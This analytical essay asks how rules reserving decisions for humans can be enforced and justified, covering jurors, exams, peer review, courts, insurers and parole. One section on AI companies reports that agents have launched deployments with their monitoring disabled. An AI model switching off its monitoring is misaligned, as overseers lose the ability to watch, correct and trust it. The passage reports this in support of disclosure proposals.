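A ban on machine advice is harder to enforce than a rule that a person must have the final say. To enforce a final-say rule, an agency needs evidence that an official opened the file, made a decision and signed it. It can also test whether officials read what they sign by planting errors in a few drafts. Enforcing a ban requires evidence that nobody used a machine, at any hour and on any device, and a court that bars jurors from using a chatbot can't run a similar test on a juror at home.

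Asking a chatbot takes less than a minute, and a verdict or a vote contains no wording that could reveal its use. The secrecy that protects honest voters and jurors also makes violations hard to detect, because officials may not watch a voter mark her ballot and English jurors may not disclose their deliberations. Agency officials are easier to monitor, at least while they use office computers, because their employer can log their activity.

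### Two English jurors

In February 2023 a jury in Bournemouth convicted Jason Smith of attempted robbery and aggravated burglary, by eleven votes to one. Shortly afterward the foreman sent the judge a note saying that a juror had mentioned doing research overnight. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R v Jason Smith* (2023), the juror had told the others about a man convicted because his DNA was on two socks found in different houses. The burglary case against Smith also relied on DNA. The juror told police that three colleagues were wavering and that he wanted to show them that other juries had convicted on similar or weaker evidence.

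The juror denied looking up the defendants, but his laptop showed that he had searched for Smith's co-defendants and read about a parole hearing for a different Jason Smith. A court convicted him of three offenses under the Juries Act. Because his research might have influenced other jurors and neither side had been able to answer it, the Court of Appeal quashed Smith's convictions and ordered a retrial, which the prosecution accepted.

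In July 2020 a Manchester jury convicted Jake Vesey of robbery. The prosecution then told the judge that a juror had reportedly spoken to Vesey's girlfriend during the trial, and the court's cameras confirmed that they had met twice. She said in a written statement that the juror had asked whether Vesey had previous convictions. She had wrongly told him there were none and mentioned that Vesey was in prison. Prosecutors charged the juror under section 20A, the ban on juror research, but he wasn't tried until April 2025. By then Vesey's girlfriend couldn't remember exactly what they had said, and she testified that Vesey had pushed her into making the statement. The judge directed the jury to acquit.

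Vesey's own conviction stood. In *R v Jake Vesey* (2025), the Court of Appeal reasoned that even if the juror's first account was true, she had learned nothing that seriously prejudiced him. Forensic evidence also linked him to a cap and a phone left at the scene.

The cameras in Manchester recorded that two people had talked, but not what they said. Footage of a juror typing on a phone would reveal about as little. The laptop in Smith's case was much better evidence, and a saved chatbot conversation could be better still, since it would contain the question and the answer. But the police examined the laptop only because the juror had told his fellow jurors about his research and a single one of the eleven had reported it.

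Most of the known cases came to light because the juror talked, so a juror who consults a chatbot at home and tells nobody is unlikely to be among them. In *HCF v The Queen* (2023), a juror had looked up the definitions of certain offenses and their sentences and told the rest of the jury. The judge learned of it from a note delivered after the verdicts, and the High Court of Australia dismissed the appeal. The prospective juror in Georgia who asked ChatGPT about a murder case also shared the answers. An article in the Queensland legal journal Hearsay describes an English solicitor, serving as a juror in 2021, who used her iPad to look up a house that featured in the evidence. The court clerk saw her do it, and someone overheard her discussing what she had found. The judge discharged the jury, the witnesses had to testify again, and she received a two-month prison sentence.

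### How many jurors look things up

The best figures come from Cheryl Thomas of University College London, who surveyed real jurors after their trials. In her 2010 study of 668 jurors, 5% of those in standard cases and 12% of those in high-profile ones admitted looking for reports of their case online, according to Luft in *MoJ report*. In a later survey of 239 jurors in London, 6% had looked up legal terms, 1% had looked up the parties and 1% had viewed the crime scene online, the Law Gazette reported in 2013. University College London's *Influencing law, policy and practice in jury trials* puts the total who used the internet in a legally problematic way at 8%.

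These percentages sound small, but a jury has twelve members. If each juror has a 5% chance of looking, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%$$

If 8% of jurors break the law, about 63% of 12-person juries would include at least one offender, and if 12% do, about 78% would. The true share of affected juries could be lower if offenders tend to sit on the same juries, or higher because people are reluctant to admit breaking the law. These figures predate chatbots. The National Law Review reports that half of Americans said in 2026 that they had used one, up from a third in 2024.

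Courts can't rely on jurors to report each other. A quarter of jurors in the later survey said they would be uncomfortable reporting a fellow juror's misuse of the internet. In the 2010 study, 48% didn't know or weren't sure what to do if something improper happened.

Many offenders apparently misunderstood the rule. Before a redesign of the official notice to jurors, 51% of a sample thought they could look up legal terms. The new notice set out the offenses in plain language beside a picture of a prison. Hearsay reports that nearly all of the next 404 jurors surveyed understood the most important prohibitions, but the survey did not measure whether they obeyed them. Misunderstanding seems a less likely explanation for the solicitor with the iPad, who had practiced law for more than 25 years.

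Courts can also give jurors less reason to look things up. Jurors most often looked up legal terms, and 85% of those who hadn't received the judge's directions in writing said written directions would have helped. The juror in Smith's case told the police, "I wanted to make sure I was doing the right thing." A clear invitation to send the judge a question might have done more to stop him than the threat of a longer sentence.

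### Exam scripts that nobody questioned

Examiners have more to work with than courts, because a candidate hands in several pages of writing. *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) studied whether markers would notice AI-written answers. In the summer of 2023, the researchers used 33 invented student accounts to submit 63 scripts, written entirely by GPT-4, to take-home psychology exams at the University of Reading. The markers, who didn't know about the test, raised no concerns about 94% of the scripts. They reported the other four, but only two of those reports mentioned AI. The AI's grades were on average about five points out of 100 higher than the real students'.

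This evidence is now dated. The markers had little experience of AI writing, and the university's marking systems included no detection software. But nobody had edited the scripts to disguise them, so the researchers thought the 6% detection rate probably overstated the markers' ability to spot AI writing.

Detection software has since become much less likely to mislabel human writing as AI-generated. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on summaries of research papers. Neither flagged any of the 306 summaries published between 2013 and 2015, before chatbots existed. Pangram missed about 3% of the new summaries that an AI wrote from the papers, and GPTZero missed about 15%. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no errors by either program on its samples, which included 200 human texts.

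Detectors do worse when AI rewrites something a person wrote. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), the detector Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human-written summaries but missed 27% to 45% of AI-rewritten ones, depending on the field. The miss rate also varied with the version of the model that did the rewriting, so a university can't assume that last year's test of its detector still holds. Karr and colleagues found that after another program reworded AI-written summaries, both detectors missed more than 96% of them.

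### Who gets accused

Even a low rate of false flags can produce many false accusations, because most candidates are honest. Suppose that AI wrote 100 of 1,000 scripts, and that a detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 80 guilty candidates and 18 innocent ones, so 18 of its 98 flags, or about one in five, are false. In general, if a share *b* of scripts is AI-written, the detector catches a share *c* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, then

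$$\text{share of flags that are false} = \frac{f(1-b)}{f(1-b) + c\,b}$$

| AI-written scripts in 1,000 | Honest scripts wrongly flagged | Guilty candidates flagged | Innocent candidates flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 80 | 18 | 18% |
| 10 | 2% | 8 | 20 | 71% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 80 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 8 | 0.2 | 2% |

The second row shows that a flag is weaker evidence of cheating when fewer candidates cheat, so a university that succeeds in discouraging cheating should trust its detector's flags less. The last two rows use the error rate from the test on 5,000 summaries. If the rate were the same for student essays, false accusations would nearly disappear.

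That rate applies only if the university acts solely when the software reports high confidence that AI wrote the text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on application essays from before ChatGPT. With GPTZero, false flags rose roughly tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" results and accepted lower confidence.

Honest candidates who use permitted help face a bigger risk of false accusation. Some universities allow students to polish their prose with AI. When Karr and colleagues had an AI do this to existing summaries, the detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of the results. If 200 of the 900 honest candidates had polished their essays this way, with permission, and the detector flagged half of them, 100 honest people would be falsely accused, more than the 80 cheats it caught. A large share of those accused would probably be writing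 in a second language. Karr and colleagues conclude that a score should never count as proof by itself, and that examiners should also look at drafts and ask the student to explain the work.

All of these tools examine wording. They can't tell whether a student who wrote every sentence herself got the argument from a chatbot.

### A conference that caught its reviewers

The most effective enforcement so far took place in scientific peer review. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two policies for its 2026 reviewers, one banning language models entirely and one allowing some help from them. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that organizers rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 reviewers connected with them broke the ban after explicitly agreeing to it. These were "reciprocal" reviewers, who must review other people's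 papers in return for submitting their own.

Intelligibberish's *ICML Rejects 497 Papers After Catching Reviewers Using AI Through Hidden Watermarks* reports that the organizers found 795 reviews by 506 people that broke the ban, about 1% of all reviews. Presumably 108 of these reviewers had no paper of their own at stake. A person checked every flagged review before the organizers acted, which matters because of the false flags in the table above.

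ICML supplied the papers that reviewers were reading, and it could reject papers that they badly wanted to publish. A court lacks both advantages, because a juror can describe the evidence to a chatbot from memory and the court has no comparable reward to withhold. Rejecting papers also probably punished co-authors who had done nothing wrong. A watermark may show that a model wrote a review, but not that a model shaped the reviewer's opinion, so the count of 795 is a minimum.

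ICML's *LLM Policy* explains that the organizers assigned policies partly at random to compare the outcomes, so they may also learn whether the ban was worth enforcing.

### Rooms, detectors and conscience

| Method | Main costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised rooms and surrendered phones | Space, staff, travel and searches | Anything people do before they enter or after they leave |
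| Detection afterward | False accusations, intrusive investigations and retrials | Advice that leaves no text, and people nobody suspects |
| Conscience, helped by clear instructions | Very little | People who are determined to cheat, or sure that the rule doesn't apply to them |

Physical control suits examinations because the whole task fits into three hours in one room. It is expensive, and Scarfe and colleagues point out that universities kept take-home exams after the pandemic partly to save money and space. Physical control is harder in trials, which last days or weeks. English judges can order jurors to hand over their phones, but only while the jurors are at court or somewhere else the court has arranged. The juror in Smith's case did his research at home. Keeping every jury in a hotel without phones would prevent this, but few courts would do that for an ordinary burglary trial,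 and few jurors would accept it for any trial.

Investigations can also harm people who did nothing wrong. Lindsay Clancy's lawyer wants the lone holdout's phone records, but Casey reports that nobody has accused that juror of wrongdoing in his service. If dissent regularly led to a phone search, future jurors would have a reason to go along with the majority.

### Glasses and hearing aids

Supervisors have mostly relied on taking away things that people can do without for a few hours. Wearable devices make this harder. Smart glasses can contain a camera, a speaker and sometimes a small display, yet they look much like ordinary glasses, and an exam candidate may need the lenses to read the paper. Many hearing aids, which their wearers also need, connect to a phone.

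An exam center can ask candidates to bring ordinary glasses and inspect them at the door. For hearing aids, it is probably fairest to agree on the device and its settings in advance, as examiners already do with other adjustments for disability. Both measures require trained staff to examine things that people wear. Blocking radio signals would not easily replace these checks, because Britain and the United States generally prohibit jammers, and small language models can run without a connection.

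Polling stations have even fewer ways to enforce a ban. Searching voters' glasses would discourage some people from voting, which would do more damage than a few voters hearing recommendations from a device. A clear ban on recording the ballot paper would at least give officials grounds to act when they notice a device.

### Whether a leaky ban is worth having

Critics can argue that a ban nobody can fully enforce only handicaps honest people. This is a reasonable objection in examinations, where candidates compete for grades and jobs, so each undetected cheat pushes honest candidates down the ranking. An examiner who can't supervise a test should probably stop treating it as a test of unaided work.

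A juror who obeys the rule is no worse off when another juror breaks it, and the group's accuracy may barely fall. In the earlier example, eleven people voting independently were right 92% of the time. If one of them secretly follows the adviser who is right 80% of the time, the group is right 93% of the time. With three followers the figure is 90%, and with six it is 80%, because six can outvote the other five. A ban that most jurors obey therefore preserves most of the benefit of independent judgment.

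A ban protects a defendant's right to answer the evidence only if every juror obeys it. If even one juror relies on a chatbot's account of the case, the defendant has faced an argument that his lawyer never heard, and he will probably never find out.

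## Who decides which decisions are reserved

In England, Parliament wrote the rule that keeps jurors from using chatbots, while in New Mexico judges wrote it. Neither the jurors nor the defendants it protects wrote the rule in either place. Constitutional courts, examination bodies and the companies that make the chatbots have reserved other decisions for human judgment. Most of these bodies have a stake in which decisions are reserved, and some are much easier to challenge than others.

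| Who draws the line | Example | Source of authority | Interest in the outcome | How the public can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Italy's parliament, on courts and professions | Elections | Votes, and the support of organized groups | Elections, lobbying and lawsuits |
| Constitutional court | Colombia's, on a judge who used ChatGPT | The constitution | Judges are ruling on judges' work | A new case, or a constitutional amendment |
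| Judges' rule committee | New Mexico's, on jurors' use of AI | The state supreme court's power over procedure | Fewer mistrials | Comments before adoption, appeals afterward |
| Examination body | ACCA, on accountancy exams taken at home | Candidates' agreement to its rules | The reputation of its qualification, and the cost of exams | Complaints, or choosing another qualification |
| AI company | Chinese chatbot makers, on the university entrance exam | Control of the product | Reputation, users and good relations with the government | Switching to another product |

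### What Italy's parliament could not add

A legislature is the obvious body to choose which decisions are reserved, because voters can remove it, but a higher law may limit what it can do. Article 3(5) of Italy's Law 132 of 2025 bars the law from imposing obligations that go beyond the EU's AI Act. The law firm Baker Botts traces this limit to the European Commission, which examined the draft under a procedure that requires governments to notify it of certain technical rules in advance. The Commission's concern is understandable, because without such a limit a company that sells hiring software across Europe would face up to 27 sets of duties.

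The law still reserves the core of judging for judges, medical decisions for doctors, and the intellectual work of lawyers and other professionals for humans. These rules fit fairly comfortably within the limit because they tell people how to do their jobs, rather than telling AI makers how to build their products. The duty of professionals to tell clients when they use AI is a harder case, because the AI Act has no general duty of this kind for, say, an accountant who drafts a letter with a chatbot. An Italian court could treat the duty as a rule of professional conduct, which Article 3(5) doesn't affect, or interpret the duty narrowly.

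Italy probably couldn't have required makers of legal software to hide a program's conclusion until the judge had recorded her own, because that would be a new duty for AI makers. Yet such a rule might do more to ensure that the judge makes the decision herself than simply declaring that the decision is hers. Italians who want one must now persuade the EU's institutions, which is much harder than persuading their own parliament.

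### The Colombian judge who asked ChatGPT

A constitutional court can rule only when a case reaches it. In Colombia, the case began when a single mother in extreme poverty sued a health insurer on behalf of her autistic son, asking it to waive the fees for his treatment and pay for his transport to therapy. She won, and in January 2023 a second judge, Juan Manuel Padilla García, upheld the ruling. He asked ChatGPT whether an autistic child is exempt from therapy fees and copied its answers into his judgment.

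In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, the Constitutional Court considered whether a judge or a program had decided the case, and whether the stated reasons might be hallucinations. It found that the judge, Padilla, had decided it. His judgment first stated its conclusion, then set out the constitutional rules and a precedent with matching facts, and then applied them to the boy, all before it introduced the questions to ChatGPT. The court therefore held that Padilla had respected the family's right to due process, although he had not fully met the standards of transparency and responsibility. He had protected the boy's privacy by keeping personal data out of his questions.

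The court's test is sensible in principle, much like having officials record their own view before they see a machine's advice. But the court inferred the order of Padilla's thinking from the order of his paragraphs, and a judge can consult a chatbot first and still put his legal analysis above its answer. The finding also fits poorly with Padilla's own statement, reported in TweakTown's *Judge uses ChatGPT in Colombian court case*, that the arguments for the decision "will be determined in line with the use of" AI. A dated note of his provisional ruling, or the chatbot's log, would have been better evidence.

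The court set out twelve principles for judges and court staff who use AI, including human control, verification and the principle that AI must not replace human reasoning ("no sustitución de la racionalidad humana"). It also gave the Superior Council of the Judiciary, which administers Colombia's courts, four months to publish guidance on generative AI. In the council's consultation, 91.68% of respondents thought guidelines were necessary. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, the guidelines require judges to verify what AI produces, disclose that they used it and keep a detailed record. Such records could supply the evidence that the court lacked in Padilla's case if they show when a judge consulted the AI as well as what the judge asked.

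Judges wrote all of these rules about judges. They know the work best, and a legislature that told them how to reason might threaten their independence. But they also have a personal stake in the rules, so they are unlikely to conclude that fewer judges are needed.

### Thirty days without a comment

Before the New Mexico Supreme Court barred jurors from using AI, it gave the public 30 days from March 6, 2025, to comment, and nobody did. This silence is weak evidence of agreement, because the people most affected had no reason to be watching. Future jurors didn't know they would serve, and future defendants have no association to monitor court websites for them. Everyone may still have agreed, since the change only added AI to a long list of forbidden resources. A committee could learn more by asking people who have just finished jury service what they had wanted to look up.

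The state has since formed a broader committee on AI in the courts, which includes judges, academics and legislators. Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico judges working on statewide guidelines for artificial intelligence use*, reports that two of its judges described their drafts to state legislators that August. They are writing separate guidelines for lawyers, court staff and people who represent themselves. One of them, Jarod Hofacket, said a mistake in a fast-food order bothers him less when a person makes it than when a kiosk does, and that having a human listen is part of going to court. Litigants may well agree, but the committee would learn more by asking them than by relying on a judge's view.

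### Switching off chatbots for an exam

About 13.4 million people took China's university entrance exam, the *gaokao*, in June 2025, and their results largely determine where they study. Ding (2025) reported in *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* that Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi suspended photo recognition during exam hours. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao still accepted photos but wouldn't answer questions about pictures of test papers. Qwen displayed a message to users that the service was frozen during exam hours from June 7 to 10.

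The companies again restricted their chatbots during the gaokao in 2026, when 12.9 million people had registered, according to Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026). On the morning of June 7, Southern Metropolis Daily reporters outside an exam center in Shenzhen sent Doubao a picture of a practice paper. On one phone Doubao replied that the function was closed for the exam, and on another it rejected the image. After the exam began, Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek rejected the same picture.

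The block was partial. Wang (2026), in *大厂AI，激战高考*, a report on the technology companies' exam services, notes that people could still identify landscapes and food, and that text chat worked as usual. Anyone outside the exam hall who had obtained a question could type it in. The main protection was still the hall, where carrying a phone or smart glasses counts as cheating even if the device is off.

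It isn't clear whether the government ordered any of this. Shan (2026) reports in *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams* that, shortly before the 2026 exam, Baidu said it hadn't yet received notice of any restrictions, while iFlytek had no definite information but expected limits on large models. A commentary from Shandong Economic Radio called the shutdown a consensus among the platforms. Chinese technology companies have strong reasons to do what officials want without waiting for an order, so a shutdown without one may not have been truly voluntary. The companies also have commercial reasons to prevent cheating, because several offer free AI advice on choosing a university once the results are out, and they would lose the trust of the families who use it if there were a cheating scandal.

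When a reservation depends on the cooperation of private companies, the companies decide how far it extends, and people outside the institution can lose a service without any say. Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025) reported that the shutdown also affected university students who weren't taking the gaokao. If a ministry had published an order, those students would at least have known whom to complain to.

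Cooperation also works only for some institutions. The gaokao takes place at known hours on a few days a year, and a handful of companies run the most popular chatbots. Jury trials take place somewhere almost every working day, so no company could block legal questions during every trial. Companies also cannot switch off a model that someone has already downloaded. A country that relied on this method would need every major company to take part, because cheats would use any chatbot that kept answering.

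### What AI companies keep for themselves

AI companies also have to decide which of their own choices to leave to people. Their AI agents already do much of the research and check most of one another's work. In November 2026 Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the safety organization Apollo Research, proposed that companies disclose three things:

- which consequential decisions they reserve for human authorization, such as starting a large training run, deploying a model internally or shutting agents down;
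- how they make sure that the people who authorize these decisions form their own judgment;
- any instance in which an AI agent made a reserved decision anyway.

A company could measure the second by slipping deliberately flawed proposals in among the real ones and reporting what share its staff rejected. American airport security already tests screeners this way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray displays. Pistillo and colleagues want the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to develop the standard, with outsiders checking what companies report. No company has yet published such a list. Anthropic has said that it is considering human approval for "certain decisions" but hasn't said which.

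The third disclosure depends heavily on the first. Agents at OpenAI have launched deployments with their monitoring disabled. If OpenAI had reserved the decision to weaken monitoring, it would have to report each case as a violation by an agent. If its list covered only training runs and public releases, it would not have to report any of them. A company could therefore avoid reporting violations by publishing a short list, which is a good reason for someone else to set a minimum list. Companies also can't report violations they don't notice, and violations are harder to notice when an agent has switched off its monitoring.

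Disclosure alone doesn't reserve any decisions, since a company could truthfully report that it reserves none. But it would let legislators see what the company had left to machines, which they now learn mostly from voluntary reports. Apollo also has an interest, since it already tests AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI and might win some of the checking work it recommends.

### Doctors and denied claims

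American health insurers often refuse to pay for a treatment, saying it isn't medically necessary. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) cites a survey in which 84% of insurers used AI or machine learning, mostly to review treatments and approve them in advance. Several states now require a health professional to make the final decision to refuse payment.

Arizona's law on health insurance denials shows why people suspect professions of reserving work for themselves. The Arizona Medical Association, which represents the state's doctors, says in *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) that it introduced the bill. An early version said that AI "may not be used to deny a claim" on medical grounds. The final text, the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), instead requires the insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually. It took effect on July 1,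 2026. Doctors gain because insurers must pay physicians to do the reviews, and because slower or rarer denials mean that more doctors get paid for treating patients. The second gain is probably worth far more to them.

The medical profession answers that the law protects patients. The bill's sponsor, Representative Julie Willoughby, told Fox News that a denial should come from someone with "the training and ethical duty to put patients first". Doctors can add that a licensing board may discipline a physician who refuses care recklessly, while a program has no license to revoke. This is a good argument, but the physician who signs the denial works for the insurer. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with a computer's help, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its system.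 Arizona's requirement of an individual review and "independent medical judgment" seems aimed at stopping doctors from signing denials in bulk like this, and its success will depend on how much time insurers give the reviewers.

A rule that goes further than its stated reason is more likely to be self-serving. Arizona's rule is restrained in one respect, since it requires a doctor to review denials but lets insurers approve treatment by machine. Doctors who only wanted reviewing work would have asked to check approvals too. Allowing only doctors to review seems harder to justify. California also accepts other licensed providers who are competent in the matter, according to KLRD's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), a briefing from Kansas's legislative researchers. If the reason for requiring doctors is their training and ethical duty, it is hard to see why an experienced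 physical therapist shouldn't judge a claim for physical therapy.

Other states have worded their rules differently. Washington requires a physician or another health professional and forbids insurers to rely on AI alone, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*. Oklahoma advanced a bill that would require human review but not necessarily independent judgment, and bills in Louisiana and New Hampshire failed, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*. Both parties have supported such laws, so doctors' lobbying probably doesn't fully explain them.

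The rule is better judged by its results than by the motives of those who lobbied for it. Suppose a program recommends 1,000 denials, and an independent panel would reject 200 of them. The rule is worth having if physicians stop 150 of those 200 before they reach patients, but if they stop only five, insurers are mostly paying physicians to sign what the program recommends. Becker's reports that Utah will require insurers to publish their approval and denial statistics from 2027, which would help, especially if the figures showed how often reviewers overrule the software.

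State legislatures also face a limit much like Italy's. ERISA, a federal law on employee benefits, overrides many state rules on health plans. It largely exempts employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves from those rules, and their plans cover well over half of the people insured through work. Federal policy can even work against state efforts to reserve decisions for people. In January 2026 Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, began a pilot in six states in which technology companies help decide which treatments to cover. *Can AI Replace Doctors?* (Arizona State Law Journal, 2026) notes that Arizona is one of them. A clinician must still make each refusal, but the companies earn a share of what Medicare saves.

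### Four criteria and one parole hearing

Whoever decides which decisions to reserve needs a criterion, and four recur in the debate. Leo XIV looks mainly at the stakes, and would keep decisions about life and freedom under human control. Ponce Solé looks at discretion, and Cox at conflicts of values that more facts can't resolve. Pistillo and colleagues add reversibility, focusing on decisions whose effects would be "severe or hard to reverse" if they were wrong.

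Suppose a man has served 12 years of a 20-year sentence for armed robbery and asks for parole. A computer program estimates a 15% chance that he will commit a violent crime within three years.

| Criterion | Must a person decide? |
|---|---|
| Stakes | Yes, since his freedom and other people's safety are at risk |
| Discretion | It depends on the wording of the parole law |
| Reversibility | Yes for release, less clearly for refusal |
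| Value conflict | Yes for how much risk to accept, no for estimating the risk |

The discretion test could treat the same prisoner differently in different states. If the law says that the parole board "may" release him when it sees fit, the test requires a person to decide. A 2018 Michigan law generally requires the board to release prisoners whose scores under official guidelines show a high probability of parole, unless it has a substantial and compelling reason to refuse. This removes most of the board's discretion in those cases, and so most of the test's reason for requiring a human decision, even though the prisoner has just as much to lose.

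Reserving irreversible decisions for people gives the oddest result of these tests when applied to parole. A parole board can reconsider a refusal next year, but nobody can undo a violent crime by someone it released. Under a strict reading, software might be allowed to keep people in prison, while only a person could let them out. Arizona's rule is the reverse, since it lets software approve a treatment but not refuse it. Counting the lost year as an irreversible harm avoids this result, but it also makes almost every serious decision irreversible, so the test adds little beyond considering the stakes.

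The value-conflict test is the most useful of the four because it divides the decision into parts. The program may well be better than the board at estimating the 15%, but it can't establish whether 15% is too high. Of every 100 such men the board keeps for another year, about 85 would not have committed a violent crime in the next three years if released. Reasonable people disagree about how many of these extra years in prison are worth one prevented robbery, and about whether remorse or the victim's wishes should count.

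A legislature could set a limit on acceptable risk that voters can see and change. It shouldn't leave the choice to the company that builds the program, because the limit may then become a default setting that the parole board never discusses. The board's members would still have to hear the prisoner and decide whether something about his case justifies an exception.

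## Whether reservations last as machines improve

A program that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending will probably be more accurate in five years, while the parole board will be about as good as it is now. A rule that reserves the decision for the board only to avoid the program's mistakes will then have lost much of its purpose. If the rule exists because people should judge one another, that reason will still hold, but following the rule will mean accepting more mistakes that the program would have avoided.

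### What better advice does to each justification

Arguments for reservations that rest on accuracy weaken first as machines improve, and can eventually reverse. Concern for accuracy now counts against English judges using chatbots for legal research, but it becomes a reason to require them once a chatbot gets the law wrong less often than a judge working alone.

| Reason for the reservation | Effect of more accurate advice | What else could defeat it |
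|---|---|---|
| Machines make too many mistakes | Weakens it, then reverses it | Better checks on the machine's work |
| Separate minds catch one another's errors | Weakens it, and defeats it once the shared adviser is more accurate than the group | Errors that the group's members already share |
| Both sides must be able to answer the evidence | None | A procedure that lets both sides see and answer the advice |
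| Nobody should be able to force or buy a vote | None | Devices that record the ballot, or programs that can infer a vote without it |
| A grade should show what the candidate can do alone | Strengthens it | Employers who no longer need the skill |
| Officials understand hardship better than software | Weakens it, if the software also gets better at noticing hardship | Officials too busy to notice it themselves |
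| Whoever judges should be someone who could stand trial | None, but the price rises | Citizens who think the price too high |

Better chatbots strengthen the case for exams that ban them, but they can also make a skill less worth testing, as calculators did with long division. An exam board may therefore keep its supervised hall and phone ban for decades while replacing most of the syllabus.

The final-say rule also catches fewer errors as advice improves. An official who reviews 50 recommendations a week receives about five wrong ones if the program is wrong one time in ten. If it is wrong one time in a thousand, she receives about one every 20 weeks, and few people can stay alert that long for something so rare. She would then hardly ever catch an error, so supporters would have to defend the rule mainly on the ground that somebody must answer for the decision.

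### The price of a reservation

Suppose an agency decides 10,000 claims a year. Officials working alone are right 85% of the time, officials who see a program's advice are right 95% of the time, and the program alone is right 97% of the time.

| Who decides the 10,000 claims | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Officials without advice | 1,500 |
| Officials with advice | 500 |
| The program alone | 300 |

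A rule that bars this agency's officials from seeing the program's advice causes 1,000 more errors a year for claimants than a rule that lets officials see it. Requiring an official to make the final decision causes only 200 more than leaving every decision to the program. Role-reversibility requires a human judge but allows that judge to use advice, so its supporters can let officials see the program's advice and have to justify only the 200 extra errors.

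An official who approves everything the program recommends makes exactly the program's 300 mistakes. Her involvement doesn't reduce accuracy, but it doesn't reserve the decision for human judgment either, because she no longer decides anything.

If better software raised the advised officials' accuracy to 99%, withholding advice would cause 1,400 extra errors instead of 1,000. The extra errors could never exceed 1,500, the total number that unaided officials make. The agency could reduce them by training the unaided officials better or by reserving fewer decisions. If only 500 of the claims required a judgment about someone's personal circumstances, and the error rates for those were the same as for the rest, withholding advice on those 500 alone would cause 50 extra errors with the current software.

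Whether 1,000 errors is too many depends on what they are. A thousand late parking refunds might be acceptable for the sake of some other public good, but a thousand families wrongly refused housing would be very hard to justify. The people who suffer the errors are also often not the ones who value the principle.

### Line judges, umpires and chess players

Sports have responded in different ways to machines that outperform people. In 2006, tennis began letting players use a ball-tracking system to challenge line calls. The Australian Open replaced all its line judges with cameras in 2021 and Wimbledon did so in 2025, but the French Open kept its line judges for 2026. In Wimbledon's first year without line judges, an operator mistakenly switched off the system on part of Centre Court. A ball landed out but the system made no call, so the umpire had the players replay the point.

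Major League Baseball took a smaller step in 2026. An umpire still calls every pitch a ball or a strike, but the batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately challenge the call, and a camera system then decides it. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the umpire was right. This reverses human review on request, since the person decides first and the machine reviews. In a trial during the 2025 preseason, players challenged about four calls a game and won just over half. Umpires get roughly 94% of ball and strike calls right, which means about nine mistakes in 150 pitches, so most mistakes presumably stood.

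The league also had to define a strike. Its rule book defined the strike zone by parts of the batter's body, but umpires called a rounder zone that changed with the state of play. The cameras use a rectangle that runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height (about 19 to 38.5 inches above the ground for someone six feet tall). Anyone who automates a legal standard has to make a similar choice, and people who preferred the flexible version may not notice that they have lost it.

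Face-to-face chess tournaments still forbid players to consult a computer, although one beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997 and a program on an ordinary phone can now beat anyone. The International Correspondence Chess Federation, whose players have days to think about each move at home, allows computer help. Correspondence chess has survived, but the great majority of top-level games are now draws.

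Two differences explain most of this. The first is whose work the machine does. Tennis and baseball brought in machines to do or check the work of officials, whose job is to get facts right and whose skill the contest doesn't test, whereas a chess program would make the decisions that the contest exists to compare. The second is whether organizers can enforce a ban. Correspondence chess has the same purpose as face-to-face chess, but organizers can't search players' homes as they can search players in a hall.

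The comparison applies quite well to some public decisions. An official checking whether an income is below a limit is like a line judge, and an exam candidate is like a chess player. Chess also shows that people can maintain a reservation for nearly 30 years after machines overtake them, if they care who makes the moves and can enforce the rule.

It applies less well to judges and juries. No camera can establish the right sentence for a burglary. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* adds that judges need conscience, the ability to see that a mechanically correct result is unacceptable and to look for another way. Defenders of the jury could say that a trial resembles face-to-face chess, because part of its purpose is for citizens to judge one another. But a jury's mistake, unlike a chess player's, can send someone else to prison.

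### Whether people object to bad machines or to machines

If most people oppose machine judges only because they think machines are inaccurate, public support for reservations should fade as the machines improve. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested this with two experiments. In September 2020, 1,710 Americans each read one of three stories, in which a man was refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, denied bail, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a person or an algorithm made the decision, whether the man had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. In March 2021, they gave 5,086 people only the bail story. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

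| Change in the procedure | Effect on fairness rating, 2020 | Effect on fairness rating, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a person | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John has a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Anyone can follow the reasoning | +0.31 | +0.30 |

Going by the 2021 experiment, people would rate an algorithm that offered a hearing and clear reasoning about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. The 2020 experiment found no clear difference between its stories, so participants didn't seem to mind a machine more when prison was at stake than when a camera was.

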